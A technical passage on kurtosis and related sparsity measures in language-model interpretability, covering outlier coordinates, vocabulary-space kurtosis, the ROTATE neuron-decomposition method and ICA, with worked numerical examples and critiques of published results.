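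The same study includes recordings from a gas compressor with a cabling fault that added large impulses to the signal. In the first badly affected recording, the kurtosis was 57.2, on the scale where a Gaussian scores 3. Over the next four recordings the impulses became more frequent and the kurtosis fell to 36.9, 24.7, 22.1 and finally 14.4, which an engineer could have mistaken for an improvement. The Jeffreys divergence, which measures how far a signal's distribution is from that of a reference recording, rose from 1.40 to 3.12. Grzesiek and colleagues explain that frequent impulses are no longer rare events and that they raise the variance against which kurtosis measures them. In an on-off signal, a drop from 57.2 to 14.4 would mean that the share of samples with an impulse had risen from 1.7 to 6.1 per cent.

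High kurtosis can also mislead. Spectral kurtosis, which is kurtosis computed separately for each frequency band, is a popular way to find the band that carries a fault signal. Michalak, Hebda-Sobkowicz and colleagues (2025), in *Non-negative tensor factorization-based dependence map analysis for local damage detection*, note that with this measure, other impulsive noise, such as the impacts of falling rock in an ore crusher, gets mistaken for a fault. To tell the two apart, their own method uses the timing of the impulses, which kurtosis discards, because damage to a rotating part causes impulses at regular intervals and falling rock does not.

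### Other measures of sparsity

Several other statistics measure how much a few values dominate a list. For a list of N non-negative values, let S be the sum of the values and Q the sum of their squares.

The firing rate is the share of values above zero, so it counts weak and strong activations equally. Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) found in *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models* that a related count, the number of non-zero coefficients in a sparse decomposition, overestimated how many features were present in synthetic data. Dividing the sum of the coefficients by the largest one gave a better estimate when few features were present.

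The Gini index, which economists use to measure inequality of wealth, sorts the values from smallest to largest and gives the k-th value, c₍ₖ₎, a weight that depends on its rank:

Gini = 1 − 2 Σ (c₍ₖ₎/S) · (N − k + ½)/N.

Treves–Rolls sparseness, which comes from neuroscience, is the squared mean divided by the mean square:

a = (S/N)² / (Q/N).

Low values of a mean high sparsity. Hoyer's measure uses the same two sums but runs from 0 for equal values to 1 for a single non-zero value:

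Hoyer = (√N − S/√Q) / (√N − 1).

L-kurtosis measures how heavy the tails are without using fourth powers. Hosking, in *Some theoretical results concerning L-moments*, builds such statistics from the expected values of small sorted samples. L-kurtosis uses four activations drawn at random and sorted from smallest (x₁) to largest (x₄). It equals a quarter of the average of x₄ − 3x₃ + 3x₂ − x₁, divided by half the average gap between two random activations. It is about 0.12 for a Gaussian and never exceeds 1. Vogel and Fennessey (1993), in *L moment diagrams should replace product moment diagrams*, recommend statistics of this kind for river and rainfall data, because ordinary kurtosis is badly biased in samples of up to 100 values, while L-kurtosis is nearly unbiased.

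The next table compares the measures on four lists of ten values. List A has eight zeros and two 1s; list B has eight zeros, a 1 and a 3; and list C has nine zeros and a 1. List D is list B with 1 added to every value.

| Measure | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess kurtosis | 0.25 | 3.52 | 5.11 | 3.52 |
| Firing rate | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Gini index | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.24 |
| Treves–Rolls (low = sparse) | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
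| Hoyer | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1 | 0.24 |
| L-kurtosis | 0.38 | 0.71 | 1 | 0.71 |

C is sparser than B, and B is sparser than A, by every measure except the firing rate. The constant added in D doesn't affect kurtosis or L-kurtosis, but it makes D much less sparse by the other measures because none of its values is near zero. For an SAE latent, zero means that the latent is inactive, so all six measures make sense. A raw projection has no natural zero point, and moving the origin changes every measure except the two kurtoses.

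None of the alternatives removes the effect of rare firing. For a long list of activations from an on-off unit with firing rate p, the Gini index is 1 − p, Treves–Rolls sparseness is p, Hoyer's measure is about 1 − √p, and L-kurtosis is 1 − 5p(1 − p). When p falls from 0.01 to 0.001, excess kurtosis rises from 95 to 995, while L-kurtosis rises from 0.95 to 0.995. The bounded measures avoid enormous values, but a single stray activation still gives the maximum L-kurtosis and Hoyer score, so any of these measures has to be reported with the number of firings.

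The Gini index is also poor at detecting a few strong events in noise, and it did badly in simulations by Grzesiek and colleagues. Adding 25 impulses of height 12 to their simulated noise increases the total magnitude by about 1 per cent but more than quadruples the sum of fourth powers.

### The Hurley–Rickard criteria

Hurley and Rickard judged their fifteen measures by six criteria, four of which come from the study of inequality. They compute kurtosis as Σc⁴/(Σc²)², without subtracting the mean or multiplying by N. Activation kurtosis does both, so it meets different criteria, as a direct check shows.

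| Criterion | Required behaviour | Their version | Activation kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robin Hood | Moving value from a larger entry to a smaller one lowers sparsity | Fails | Fails |
| Scaling | Multiplying all entries by a constant changes nothing | Meets | Meets |
| Rising Tide | Adding a constant to all entries lowers sparsity | Meets | Fails |
| Cloning | Duplicating the whole list changes nothing | Fails | Meets |
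| Bill Gates | Sparsity rises as one entry becomes extremely large | Meets | Meets, unless all other entries are equal |
| Babies | Adding zeros raises sparsity | Fails | Fails in general, but holds for rare on-off units |

List B shows the Robin Hood failure. Moving 0.1 from the 1 to one of the zeros spreads the activity more evenly, yet the excess kurtosis rises from 3.52 to 3.80. The transfer lowers the variance but leaves the 3 unchanged, so the 3 becomes more of an outlier. Kurtosis can therefore rise because a unit's moderate firings weaken, even if its strongest firings stay the same.

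Of the fifteen measures, only the Gini index met all six criteria. Hoyer's measure failed only Cloning, because its scale depends on N. The scale of Treves–Rolls sparseness doesn't depend on N, and the measure meets all six criteria if we count low values as sparse. *Toward Unifying Group Fairness Evaluation from a Sparsity Perspective* (2025) lists a newer measure, the PQ index, that also meets all six.

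A measure that meets all six criteria is not necessarily the best choice for every unit. Cloning matters whenever researchers compare samples of different sizes, and activation kurtosis satisfies it. Requiring Rising Tide is useful for latents, but for raw projections it would make the result depend on an arbitrary choice of zero point.

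## Kurtosis taken over coordinates, weights and vocabulary

Activation kurtosis is only one of several quantities that papers call "kurtosis". The table below compares six of them.

| Kurtosis | What stays fixed | What the average runs over | What a high value means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | One unit | Inputs | The unit is far from its mean on a few inputs |
| Coordinate | One token's activation vector | Coordinates of the vector | A few coordinates are far larger than the rest |
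| Activation size | One layer | Coordinates, each summarised by its typical size over inputs | A few coordinates are usually large |
| Weight | A set of weight matrices | Individual weights | A few weights are far larger than the rest |
| Decoder weight | One SAE latent | Neurons | A few neurons have large weights in the latent's decoder vector |
| Vocabulary | One weight vector | Tokens in the vocabulary | The vector gives extreme scores to a few tokens |

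Activation kurtosis, taken over tokens, and coordinate kurtosis, taken over coordinates, can give very different results for the same network. Suppose one of a layer's 1,280 coordinates equals 20 on one token in a thousand and 0 on the rest, while the other coordinates are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1. The unusual coordinate has an excess activation kurtosis of 995. The coordinate kurtosis is about 74 on the tokens where that coordinate fires and 3 on the others, so its average over tokens is 3.07, close to the Gaussian value of 3. If the unusual coordinate equalled 20 on every token, the coordinate kurtosis would always be about 74, but the activation kurtosis would be undefined because the coordinate would never vary.

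### Coordinates of one activation vector

The residual stream is the vector passed from layer to layer at each token. Each layer reads it through one matrix and adds its result through another. Rotating the residual stream and adjusting all these matrices to match would leave the model computing the same function in different coordinates. In theory, no coordinate should be special. Yet Tim Dettmers observed that in large models a few coordinates reach values up to 20 times larger than any other. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) investigates why.

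They call a basis (a choice of coordinate axes) privileged if its axes differ systematically from random directions, and they use kurtosis to detect one. If the axes are arbitrary, each feature points in a random direction relative to them. You can generate a random direction by drawing every coordinate from the same Gaussian and rescaling the vector to length 1, so a feature's contributions to the d coordinates look like d Gaussian samples, each about 1/√d of the feature's size. The sum of several such features is also Gaussian, so the kurtosis across coordinates should be about 3. A higher value implies a privileged basis. A value of 3 doesn't rule one out, because the coordinates of a privileged basis could happen to be Gaussian too.

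Elhage and colleagues computed the kurtosis for each token in a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates. The average over tokens was far above 3. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at least once in a batch of about 131,000 tokens. When they applied a fixed random rotation to the same vectors, the kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3.

This fall was inevitable, since a random rotation turns any vector into a random direction of the same length. Rotation preserves every length and angle, so any linear readout that worked before still works once it is rotated the same way. The vectors represent the same features at a kurtosis of 3 as they did at a much higher value. Coordinate kurtosis therefore depends on how features line up with the axes and can't show how many meanings a vector or direction has.

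### Where outlier coordinates come from

One suspected cause was layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream before each layer and has a separate learned scale for every coordinate. Elhage and colleagues trained a model with a single scale for all coordinates. It performed as well as the original, and its kurtosis was similar or slightly higher.

Another possible cause was rounding error. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. To test this, the researchers rotated the weights of the trained single-scale model. The loss barely changed, so the finished model did not depend on its particular axes. They then trained two models with fixed random rotations built in. In the first, every layer applied the same rotation when reading from the residual stream and reversed it when writing. In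 the second, each read and each write had its own rotation. Both models learned as well as the original, and the kurtosis of their residual streams was almost exactly 3.

In the model with the shared rotation, the outliers had moved to the rotated axes, which the layers used for their computations. When the researchers measured the model's vectors in those axes, the tails were as heavy as the original model's. In the model with independent rotations, the tails were only slightly heavier than Gaussian. Large outliers thus seem to need many layers that share the same axes.

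These results suggested that Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, was the cause. Adam keeps a running average of each weight's squared gradient and divides that weight's update by the square root of the average. Because it treats every weight separately, the result of training depends on the axes. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) makes updates proportional to the gradient and does not have this dependence. Elhage and colleagues considered Adam the most likely cause but had not tested this directly.

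*S2D* (2026), a paper on making models easier to compress, cites work in which excess kurtosis grew beyond 100 under Adam and stayed much lower under SGD. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, trained versions of GPT-2 with 130 million parameters and computed kurtosis over the coordinates at each token and layer. They also designed OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradients, applies Adam's rule and rotates the update back. Their softmax-1 changes attention, the mechanism through which a token draws on earlier tokens, so that an attention head can give little weight to every token. The standard softmax forces the weights to add up to 1.

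| Optimiser | Attention | Normalisation | Kurtosis | Perplexity (low = better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Softmax-1 | One scale | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | Softmax-1 | One scale | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum | Softmax-1 | One scale | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | Softmax-1 | One scale | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | Softmax-1 | One scale | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | Standard softmax | One scale | 323.0 | 27.3 |
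| OrthoAdam | Softmax-1 | One scale per coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |

The two SGD models trained eight times longer than the others, so their perplexities are not directly comparable. The optimiser still has a very large effect on kurtosis. RMSProp, which like Adam divides by a running average of squared gradients, also produces outliers. But in the last two rows, kurtosis is high again with either the standard softmax or separate scales, even under OrthoAdam, so Adam is not the only cause.

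In longer training runs, OrthoAdam with the standard softmax gave an average kurtosis of 446.4 at the first token and 20.2 at later ones, while Adam with softmax-1 gave 175.4 and 144.2. Adam therefore seems to cause most of the outliers at later tokens, while the standard softmax mainly enlarges those at the first token.

Coordinate kurtosis also depends on a model's width. Kaul and colleagues show that with one sufficiently large outlier among Gaussian coordinates, kurtosis grows in proportion to the number of coordinates. In a vector of 1,280 coordinates, an outlier 100 times the standard deviation of the others gives a kurtosis of about 1,006, close to the maximum of 1,278 for that length. In their standard GPT-2 models, average kurtosis at tokens after the first rose from 77.9 with 60 million parameters to 351.9 with 1.4 billion. Greater width alone may explain part of this rise.

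### Outlier size, structure and meaning

Most researchers who measure these outliers want to compress models through quantisation, which stores numbers in fewer bits by rounding them to a limited set of levels. One very large value stretches the range those levels have to cover, leaving few levels for ordinary values. Coordinate kurtosis is useful for quantisation whether or not the outliers mean anything.

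Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, show that a model's ability depends little on outlier coordinates. They trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. The excess kurtosis was 1,818.56 with Adam and 1,575.12 with Muon, an optimiser that does not rescale each weight's update separately. Combining Muon with a single normalisation scale and an extra learned matrix next to the embeddings reduced it to 0.04. Before quantisation, the Adam model averaged 41.5 on ten benchmarks and the model with near-zero kurtosis averaged 41.4, so a model can represent the features it needs for that level of performance without outlier coordinates. With 4-bit weights, activations and stored attention values, the averages were 26.8 and 37.5 respectively.

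Kaul and colleagues observed that the same coordinates were large whatever the input, and they hypothesise that these coordinates don't correspond to any meaningful feature of the text. A coordinate that is always large does little to distinguish one input from another, but it may still be necessary to the computation. Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*, cites earlier work in which setting a few massive activations to zero made a model collapse.

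Vemula uses excess kurtosis to measure the size of outliers and measures their structure separately. Structure includes persistence, the share of layers in which the same coordinate is the largest outlier, and start-token concentration, the coordinate's size at the first token divided by its size over all tokens. The experiment split the residual stream into a scratch channel that layers could overwrite and a protected channel that supplied the final prediction. If outliers arise only because one stream serves both purposes, the protected channel should not develop them.

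The protected channel still developed an outlier coordinate. In models with 290 million parameters, the largest coordinate's average size was 28.3 times the median in a standard model and 7.0 times in the protected channel. But its start-token concentration was higher in the protected channel, at 3.36 compared with 1.01 in the standard model. Its persistence was 0.58 in the protected channel and 0.92 in the standard model, but rose to 0.96 in the protected channel when a stronger penalty discouraged writing to it. The outlier became smaller while parts of its structure became more pronounced, so a fall in kurtosis need not mean that the model has stopped using an outlier coordinate.

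Vemula concludes that massive activations probably serve a function, but *S2D* argues that their extreme size is mostly a by-product of optimisation, although the directions involved represent meaningful content. These positions are partly compatible, since a coordinate can have a function without needing to be so large. Neither position implies that a larger outlier has a clearer meaning.

Even quantisation researchers take kurtosis over different distributions, which causes confusion. *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Neural Network Training* (2024) computes it over the typical sizes of a layer's neurons. This kurtosis ranges from 1, when all sizes are equal, to the number of neurons, d, when one neuron dominates, so 3 is not the natural baseline. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports kurtosis for each channel, or coordinate. It was below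 10 in models with linear attention, which needs less computation than standard attention, and above 30 in parts of a standard model.

*When Flat Minima Fail* (2026) tests whether growing outliers explain why a model becomes harder to quantise to 4 bits late in training. The excess kurtosis of the model's weights rose from 1.2 to 27.9 during the first two phases of training, then declined in the third as 4-bit performance collapsed. The paper treats this as refuting the outlier explanation that Park and colleagues proposed. But Park and colleagues had measured activations, and a decline in weight kurtosis doesn't show that activation outliers declined too.

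### Decoder weights over neurons

The axes matter more inside an MLP than in the residual stream, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. It is therefore reasonable to ask whether an SAE latent corresponds to one neuron, a few or many. Nanda's *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* (2023) investigates this for an SAE with 16,384 latents, trained on the 2,048 neurons of a one-layer language model.

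For each latent, Nanda computed the kurtosis of the 2,048 weights in its decoder vector and compared it with that of random Gaussian vectors. Apart from a large group that were very rarely active, almost all latents had higher kurtosis than the random vectors, some as high as 1,700. The neuron axes are therefore privileged, as we would expect from the activation function.

Most latents still involved many neurons. Nanda squared each latent's decoder weights and calculated what share of the total came from the largest ones. A latent counted as dense if its top ten neurons supplied less than 35 per cent, and 92.1 per cent of latents were dense. Another 3.9 per cent depended mainly on one neuron, and 4.0 per cent on roughly two to ten.

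The two findings are consistent because a few moderately large weights can raise kurtosis. If one neuron supplies 10 per cent of the squared weight and the other 2,047 weights are Gaussian, the excess kurtosis is about 20, although 90 per cent of the squared weight lies elsewhere. The excess kurtosis of random Gaussian vectors of this length typically differs from zero by only about 0.1, so even a slight preference for certain neurons is detectable. A value of 1,700 requires one neuron to supply roughly 90 per cent of the squared weight.

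High decoder-weight kurtosis thus shows that a latent lines up with particular neurons, but not that it has one meaning, because the neuron that dominates it may itself be polysemantic. Dense latents can also be interpretable. Of the first eight latents that Nanda examined, leaving out the very rare ones, six seemed interpretable, including some fairly dense ones. That is a tiny, informal sample, and Nanda did not study whether kurtosis and interpretability were related.

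### Scores over the vocabulary

Vocabulary kurtosis has a closer connection to meaning, because tokens are pieces of language that people can read. At the end of a language model, the unembedding matrix U converts the residual stream into one score for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying a neuron's weight vector w by the same matrix gives a list of scores,

z = wU.

If w is the neuron's output vector, the tokens with the highest scores in z are those the neuron promotes most directly. Vocabulary kurtosis is the excess kurtosis of z over all tokens. It uses only the model's weights, so the choice of test corpus does not affect it.

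High vocabulary kurtosis means that a few tokens have extreme scores, but those tokens need not have anything in common. Take a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens, as in the Gemma 2 models, and a weight vector whose scores are Gaussian except for 50 tokens that score 10 standard deviations higher. The excess kurtosis is about 1.9, whether all 50 tokens concern horse riding or half concern riding and half concern platforms. If 50 tokens about riding and another 50 about platforms score 10 standard deviations higher, the excess kurtosis rises to about 3.6, so a vector with two topics can have higher kurtosis than a vector with one.

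Still, there is a reason to expect mixtures to score lower. If we add two independent vectors of equal length, each with an excess kurtosis of 1.9, each supplies half the variance of the combined scores. The general rule for sums then gives an excess kurtosis of 2 × (½)² × 1.9, or about 0.95. Mixing lowers kurtosis here because the peaks shrink while the background noise stays the same. This supports using kurtosis to search for the parts of a particular vector more than using it to rank different neurons, since one neuron's concepts may have larger peaks than another's.

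### Known concept vectors

*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, by Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, provides the most direct test of vocabulary kurtosis as a sign of a single meaning. It compares the vocabulary kurtosis of concept vectors with that of random neurons from the same layers. Concept vectors are neuron output vectors that Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces*, had linked to specific concepts in the language models Llama-2-7B and OLMo-7B. The median concept vector ranked at the 90th percentile for kurtosis in Llama-2-7B and at the 95th in OLMo-7B.

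The separation is clear, but it doesn't show how many high-kurtosis neurons are concept vectors. In Llama-2-7B, half of the concept vectors and about a tenth of the random neurons have kurtosis above the 90th percentile. If one neuron in a hundred were a concept vector of this kind, concept vectors would make up only about 5 per cent of the neurons above that percentile. The same calculation gives about 10 per cent for OLMo-7B. The other high-scoring neurons might also be monosemantic, but this comparison doesn't test that.

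The test is also partly circular, because Hong and colleagues found the concept vectors by inspecting their vocabulary projections, the same scores that vocabulary kurtosis summarises. A neuron that responds to one kind of event but has no recognisable pattern among its top tokens would have had little chance of being selected. The selection therefore favours neurons whose meaning is visible in the vocabulary, and these are the most likely to have a few scores far above the rest.

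The test is only partly circular, because recognising a concept depends on which tokens rank highest, while kurtosis depends on how far their scores lie from the others. A perfectly Gaussian list of scores could have 50 words about riding at the top, so the percentile result is some evidence that coherent top tokens tend to have extreme scores. Hong and colleagues also found that removing concept vectors removed the associated knowledge from the model. This is evidence, independent of the projections, that the vectors matter for their concepts, but it doesn't establish that each vector serves only one concept. A non-circular test would choose neurons by the inputs they respond to, without looking at the vocabulary scores, and then compare their kurtosis.

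Avrahamy and colleagues base a second argument on training. In OLMo-2-7B, median vocabulary kurtosis started near zero, rose sharply early in training, and became highest in the middle and final layers, which shows that the model learns the pattern. But coordinate kurtosis also grows during training with Adam, and that growth reflects outlier coordinates, so growth during training is weak evidence of monosemanticity.

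### How ROTATE searches for channels

If a polysemantic neuron is a mixture of directions with high kurtosis, an algorithm might recover them by searching for such directions near the neuron's weight vector. Avrahamy and colleagues' method, ROTATE, does this one direction at a time. It resembles independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for non-Gaussian directions in data, but it needs only one weight vector and the unembedding matrix.

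Each search starts from a random vector h, which defines the matrix

R = I − 2hhᵀ/|h|²,

where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying w by R reflects it into a new vector v = wR of the same length. (Despite the name, a single step is a reflection, but using two reflections to make a true rotation gave practically the same results.) Gradient descent then adjusts h to minimise

loss = −λ log(1 + Kurt(vU)) + 1 − cos(v, w).

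The first term rewards high vocabulary kurtosis, the rest penalises directions that point away from w, and the weight λ sets the balance between them. At λ = 0.3, one of the values Avrahamy and colleagues tried, doubling 1 + Kurt reduces the loss by about 0.21, as much as raising the cosine by 0.21. Without the penalty, the search could settle on a high-kurtosis direction unrelated to the neuron.

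When a search ends, the resulting v is a vocabulary channel. ROTATE then masks the tokens whose scores lie more than a set number of standard deviations from the mean, so that they no longer count towards kurtosis, and starts another search. Over 20 searches per neuron, the channels together accounted for 78 per cent of the weight vector's length with masking and 19 per cent without it, because the unmasked searches kept finding nearly the same direction. Subtracting each channel from w instead, as is usual in ICA, also worked less well than masking.

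For the main experiments, the researchers ran 50 searches on every weight vector. They chose this number so that the channels would rebuild most of the vector, so the number of channels is not an estimate of how many meanings a neuron has. For one Gemma neuron, the channels included one for "ride" and "riding", one for "platform" and one for "school". Another of its weight vectors had a channel for the letters "gl", which is a consistent pattern but hardly a concept.

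Avrahamy and colleagues also found that the search often converged on glitch tokens, which are vocabulary entries that received too little training. Some of these have extremely long unembedding vectors. A token's score is the product of v and its unembedding vector, so this length alone can produce an extreme score. In a vocabulary of 256,000, one token at 50 standard deviations gives an excess kurtosis of about 24, more than ten times the 1.9 from 50 related tokens at 10 standard deviations. The highest vocabulary kurtosis can therefore come from a defect in the vocabulary. Avrahamy and colleagues mask all known glitch tokens from the start, and the method works only after someone has identified and excluded them.

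Repeated runs of ROTATE find similar channels, with an average cosine similarity of 0.9 between matched channels across four random starts on 50 neurons. This shows that the search is stable, but a search that always ended at the same glitch token would also be stable.

### Whether the channels describe the neuron

The channels' top tokens are often not tokens that the neuron scores highly. In a sample of 20 Gemma neurons, 97.1 per cent of these tokens fell outside the top 200 of the neuron's own projection. Their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to the median of about 128,000 expected for randomly chosen tokens. The 2.9 per cent in the top 200 are far more than the 0.08 per cent expected by chance, so there is some connection. Avrahamy and colleagues take the ranks as evidence that ROTATE uncovers tokens which the ordinary projection misses, but one would have to run the model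 to show that most of these tokens matter to the neuron.

For the faithfulness test, a language model first wrote a description of each channel from its top tokens and from texts that activated it. Another prompt produced 40 sentences that matched the description and 40 unrelated ones. A channel passed if the neuron's peak activation was significantly higher on the matching sentences. For the completeness test, the researchers took texts that strongly activated a neuron and found the channel most aligned with each text. A language model then had to pick that channel's description from a list of five, four of which came from other neurons.

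Both comparison methods used the latents from public SAEs that best matched the neuron's weights in direction. One used existing descriptions of those latents, and the other generated new descriptions in the same way as for ROTATE. The next table gives the share of channels that passed the faithfulness test and the share of correct choices in the completeness test.

| Model and layer | Test | ROTATE | SAE, existing descriptions | SAE, new descriptions | Random |
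|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | Faithfulness | 0.71 | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
| | Completeness | 0.55 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | Faithfulness | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| | Completeness | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | Faithfulness | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.17 |
| | Completeness | 0.55 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 | Faithfulness | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
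| | Completeness | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.20 |

ROTATE scored highest throughout, so its channels capture something about how neurons behave on real text. The comparison somewhat favored ROTATE, though, because it had 50 channels per weight vector to match against each text, while the SAE methods had 15 latents per neuron and used SAEs that were not trained to break up neuron weights.

Every channel came from a search for high vocabulary kurtosis, yet between 29 and 54 per cent failed the faithfulness test, depending on the layer. Passing shows that the described concept activates the neuron more than unrelated text does, but a channel could pass and still respond to a second concept that the description left out.

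In another experiment, Avrahamy and colleagues removed single channels from a neuron's weights. Removing the channel most aligned with an input reduced the neuron's activation on that input to nearly zero, while removing a different channel left it almost unchanged. The size of the contrast suggests that the channels are well separated, though some contrast was inevitable because the researchers had assigned each input to the channel with which it had the largest dot product. On the output side, they fed a neuron's output vector into the model and recorded the tokens the model generated. Removing a channel made that channel's tokens 87 to 90 per cent less frequent on average, while removing a different channel made them 14 to 24 per cent more frequent.

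Combining the channel descriptions also produced better descriptions of whole neurons. The combined descriptions won 63 to 69 per cent of comparisons against descriptions based on a neuron's strongest activations, when tested on texts that activated the neuron moderately. But the judging instructions favoured broad descriptions, because a description was to win if any one of its themes explained the text, with no penalty for the others. One winning description listed sleep, returning, bursting, hanging and code that filters arrays. These wins show that the channels together cover much of what a polysemantic neuron does, but they don't show that each channel has a single meaning.

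Low vocabulary kurtosis doesn't prove that a neuron is polysemantic either. Avrahamy and colleagues point out that some neurons work in directions that have little to do with the vocabulary, such as neurons that regulate the confidence of the model's predictions or process a token's position. Such a neuron could have a single, well-defined role and still give no token an unusual score.

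## Finding features by maximising kurtosis

ICA, the older method that ROTATE resembles, uses non-Gaussian directions to recover the hidden causes behind a set of measurements. If non-Gaussianity is measured by activation kurtosis, there is a proof that, under certain assumptions, kurtosis peaks exactly at the directions that read out one feature each. This proof is the best theoretical case for linking kurtosis with a single meaning, but language models probably violate several of its assumptions.

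### Why mixing lowers kurtosis

ICA treats each activation vector x as a linear mix of independent hidden variables, or sources:

x = A z + μ.

Each entry of z is one source, the matching column of A is that source's direction in x, and μ is a constant vector. In a language model, the sources would be the strengths of the features. No method can recover the order, sign or scale of the sources (Forré, 2026, *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*). For example, doubling a source and halving its column leaves x unchanged.

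Scale every source to have mean 0 and variance 1. A projection of x is then a weighted sum of the sources, and it has variance 1 if the squared weights add up to 1. Since wᵢ² is source i's share of that variance, the general rule for sums of independent parts gives

excess kurtosis = Σ wᵢ⁴ κᵢ,

where κᵢ is the excess kurtosis of source i.

In an equal mix of two sources, each weight is 1/√2 and its fourth power is ¼, so if both sources have excess kurtosis κ, the mix has κ/4 + κ/4 = κ/2. An equal mix of ten such sources has κ/10.

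Forré proves that the highest absolute kurtosis belongs to a single source rather than a mix. This is because the fourth powers of the weights add up to at most (Σwᵢ²)² = 1, and equal 1 only when one weight is 1 or −1 and the rest are zero.

The other sources are peaks too, as long as their excess kurtosis is positive. If the first of two sources supplies a share s of the variance, the mix has an excess kurtosis of s²κ₁ + (1 − s)²κ₂. This is an upward-opening parabola, so it peaks at both ends, where only one source remains. The same argument works with more sources, and Auddy and Yuan (2023), in *Large Dimensional Independent Component Analysis*, state the general result that the local optima are exactly the source directions. A search that climbs to a local maximum therefore ends at a single source, though not necessarily the one with the highest kurtosis.

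### Whitening and FastICA

The argument holds only if the projection onto every direction has variance 1. Whitening ensures this by subtracting the mean activation vector and multiplying by the inverse square root of the covariance matrix, which makes the coordinates uncorrelated, each with variance 1. The source directions are then at right angles to one another, so only a rotation is left to find.

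Principal component analysis (PCA) can't find that rotation, because it picks the directions with the largest variance and the variance is now the same in every direction. If the sources are Gaussian, no method can find the rotation, since rotating independent Gaussians of equal variance leaves their distribution unchanged. Auddy and Yuan note that ICA can still work if only one source is Gaussian, since its direction is the one that remains after the others are found.

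FastICA, which Hyvärinen and Oja proposed in 1997, is the standard search algorithm. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, derives its update. Given a current direction u and whitened activations x, the algorithm computes

v = mean(x (u·x)³) − 3u

and rescales v to length 1 to get the next direction. Rewriting the update in terms of the sources shows why it works: each weight wᵢ becomes proportional to κᵢwᵢ³. If two sources have the same kurtosis and supply 60 and 40 per cent of the variance, the larger share grows to 77 per cent after one step, 97.5 after two and 99.998 after three. To find more sources, the algorithm either repeats the search at right angles to the directions it already has or updates a whole set at once.

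Kurtosis is a fragile target because one extreme value can dominate it. Hyvärinen, in *A Family of Fixed-Point Algorithms for Independent Component Analysis*, shows that ICA can use almost any error function instead, including ones that are robust against outliers. Lecture slides by Miettinen (2017) give the usual recipe, which chooses a function G and compares its average over the projection y with its average over a standard Gaussian v:

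score ∝ (mean G(y) − mean G(v))².

Taking G(y) = y⁴ gives the square of the excess kurtosis. A common substitute is G(y) = log cosh y, which grows roughly in proportion to |y| when |y| is large, so a value ten standard deviations from the mean contributes 9.3 instead of 10,000. Much applied work, including ICA on language models, uses log cosh. Strictly speaking, that work doesn't maximise kurtosis, and the proof above doesn't directly cover it.

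### The link to dictionary learning

An SAE is one way of learning a dictionary, which is a set of directions chosen so that each data vector can be rebuilt from a few of them. In *Complete Dictionary Learning via $\ell^4$-Norm Maximization over the Orthogonal Group*, Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2019) learn a dictionary by putting the data vectors in the columns of a matrix Y and finding the orthogonal matrix A that maximises the sum of the fourth powers of the entries of AY. Orthogonal matrices preserve length, and among vectors of the same length, the sum of fourth powers is largest when only one entry is nonzero. For example, the sum is 1 for (1, 0) but about ½ for (0.71, 0.71), which has about the same length.

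Zhai and colleagues assume that every source is zero with the same probability, 1 − θ, and Gaussian otherwise. Every unit-length direction then has the same variance, so the second term in the kurtosis formula is constant and maximising fourth powers is the same as maximising kurtosis. Like FastICA, their algorithm cubes the projections, but it updates the whole dictionary at once and replaces the result with the nearest orthogonal matrix. They prove that, with enough data, the dictionary that maximises the fourth powers is close to the true one, up to order and sign.

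So kurtosis maximisation and sparse dictionary learning can be the same problem. But Zhai and colleagues treat only complete dictionaries, which have as many directions as the space has dimensions, whereas SAE dictionaries have many more.

### Invisible sources and small samples

A source can be non-Gaussian and still have zero excess kurtosis. Forré's example takes the values −a and a with probability 1/6 each and is otherwise zero. Another example is an on-off feature that fires on about 21 per cent of inputs. In principle, identifying the sources requires only that they aren't Gaussian, but a search based on kurtosis can't detect a source whose excess kurtosis is zero. An on-off feature that fires on half of all inputs has an excess kurtosis of −2, which is a minimum, so a search for high values moves away from it.

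The proof also applies to the true kurtosis, but a search can use only the kurtosis of a sample. In d dimensions, a whitened activation vector typically has length √d, so its projection onto its own direction is √d, and the fourth power of that is d². In a sample of n vectors, this one vector therefore adds about d²/n to the kurtosis along its direction, even if no feature lies there. With 768 dimensions, it adds about 59 in a sample of 10,000 activations and about 0.6 in a sample of a million.

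Auddy and Yuan prove that if n is much smaller than d², the direction with the highest sample kurtosis is nearly at right angles to every source. The theorem assumes that the sources' kurtosis stays within fixed limits, so this is less of a problem for rare features with kurtosis in the thousands. It is a greater problem when a few tokens have unusually long vectors, because their effect grows with the fourth power of their length.

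### More features than dimensions

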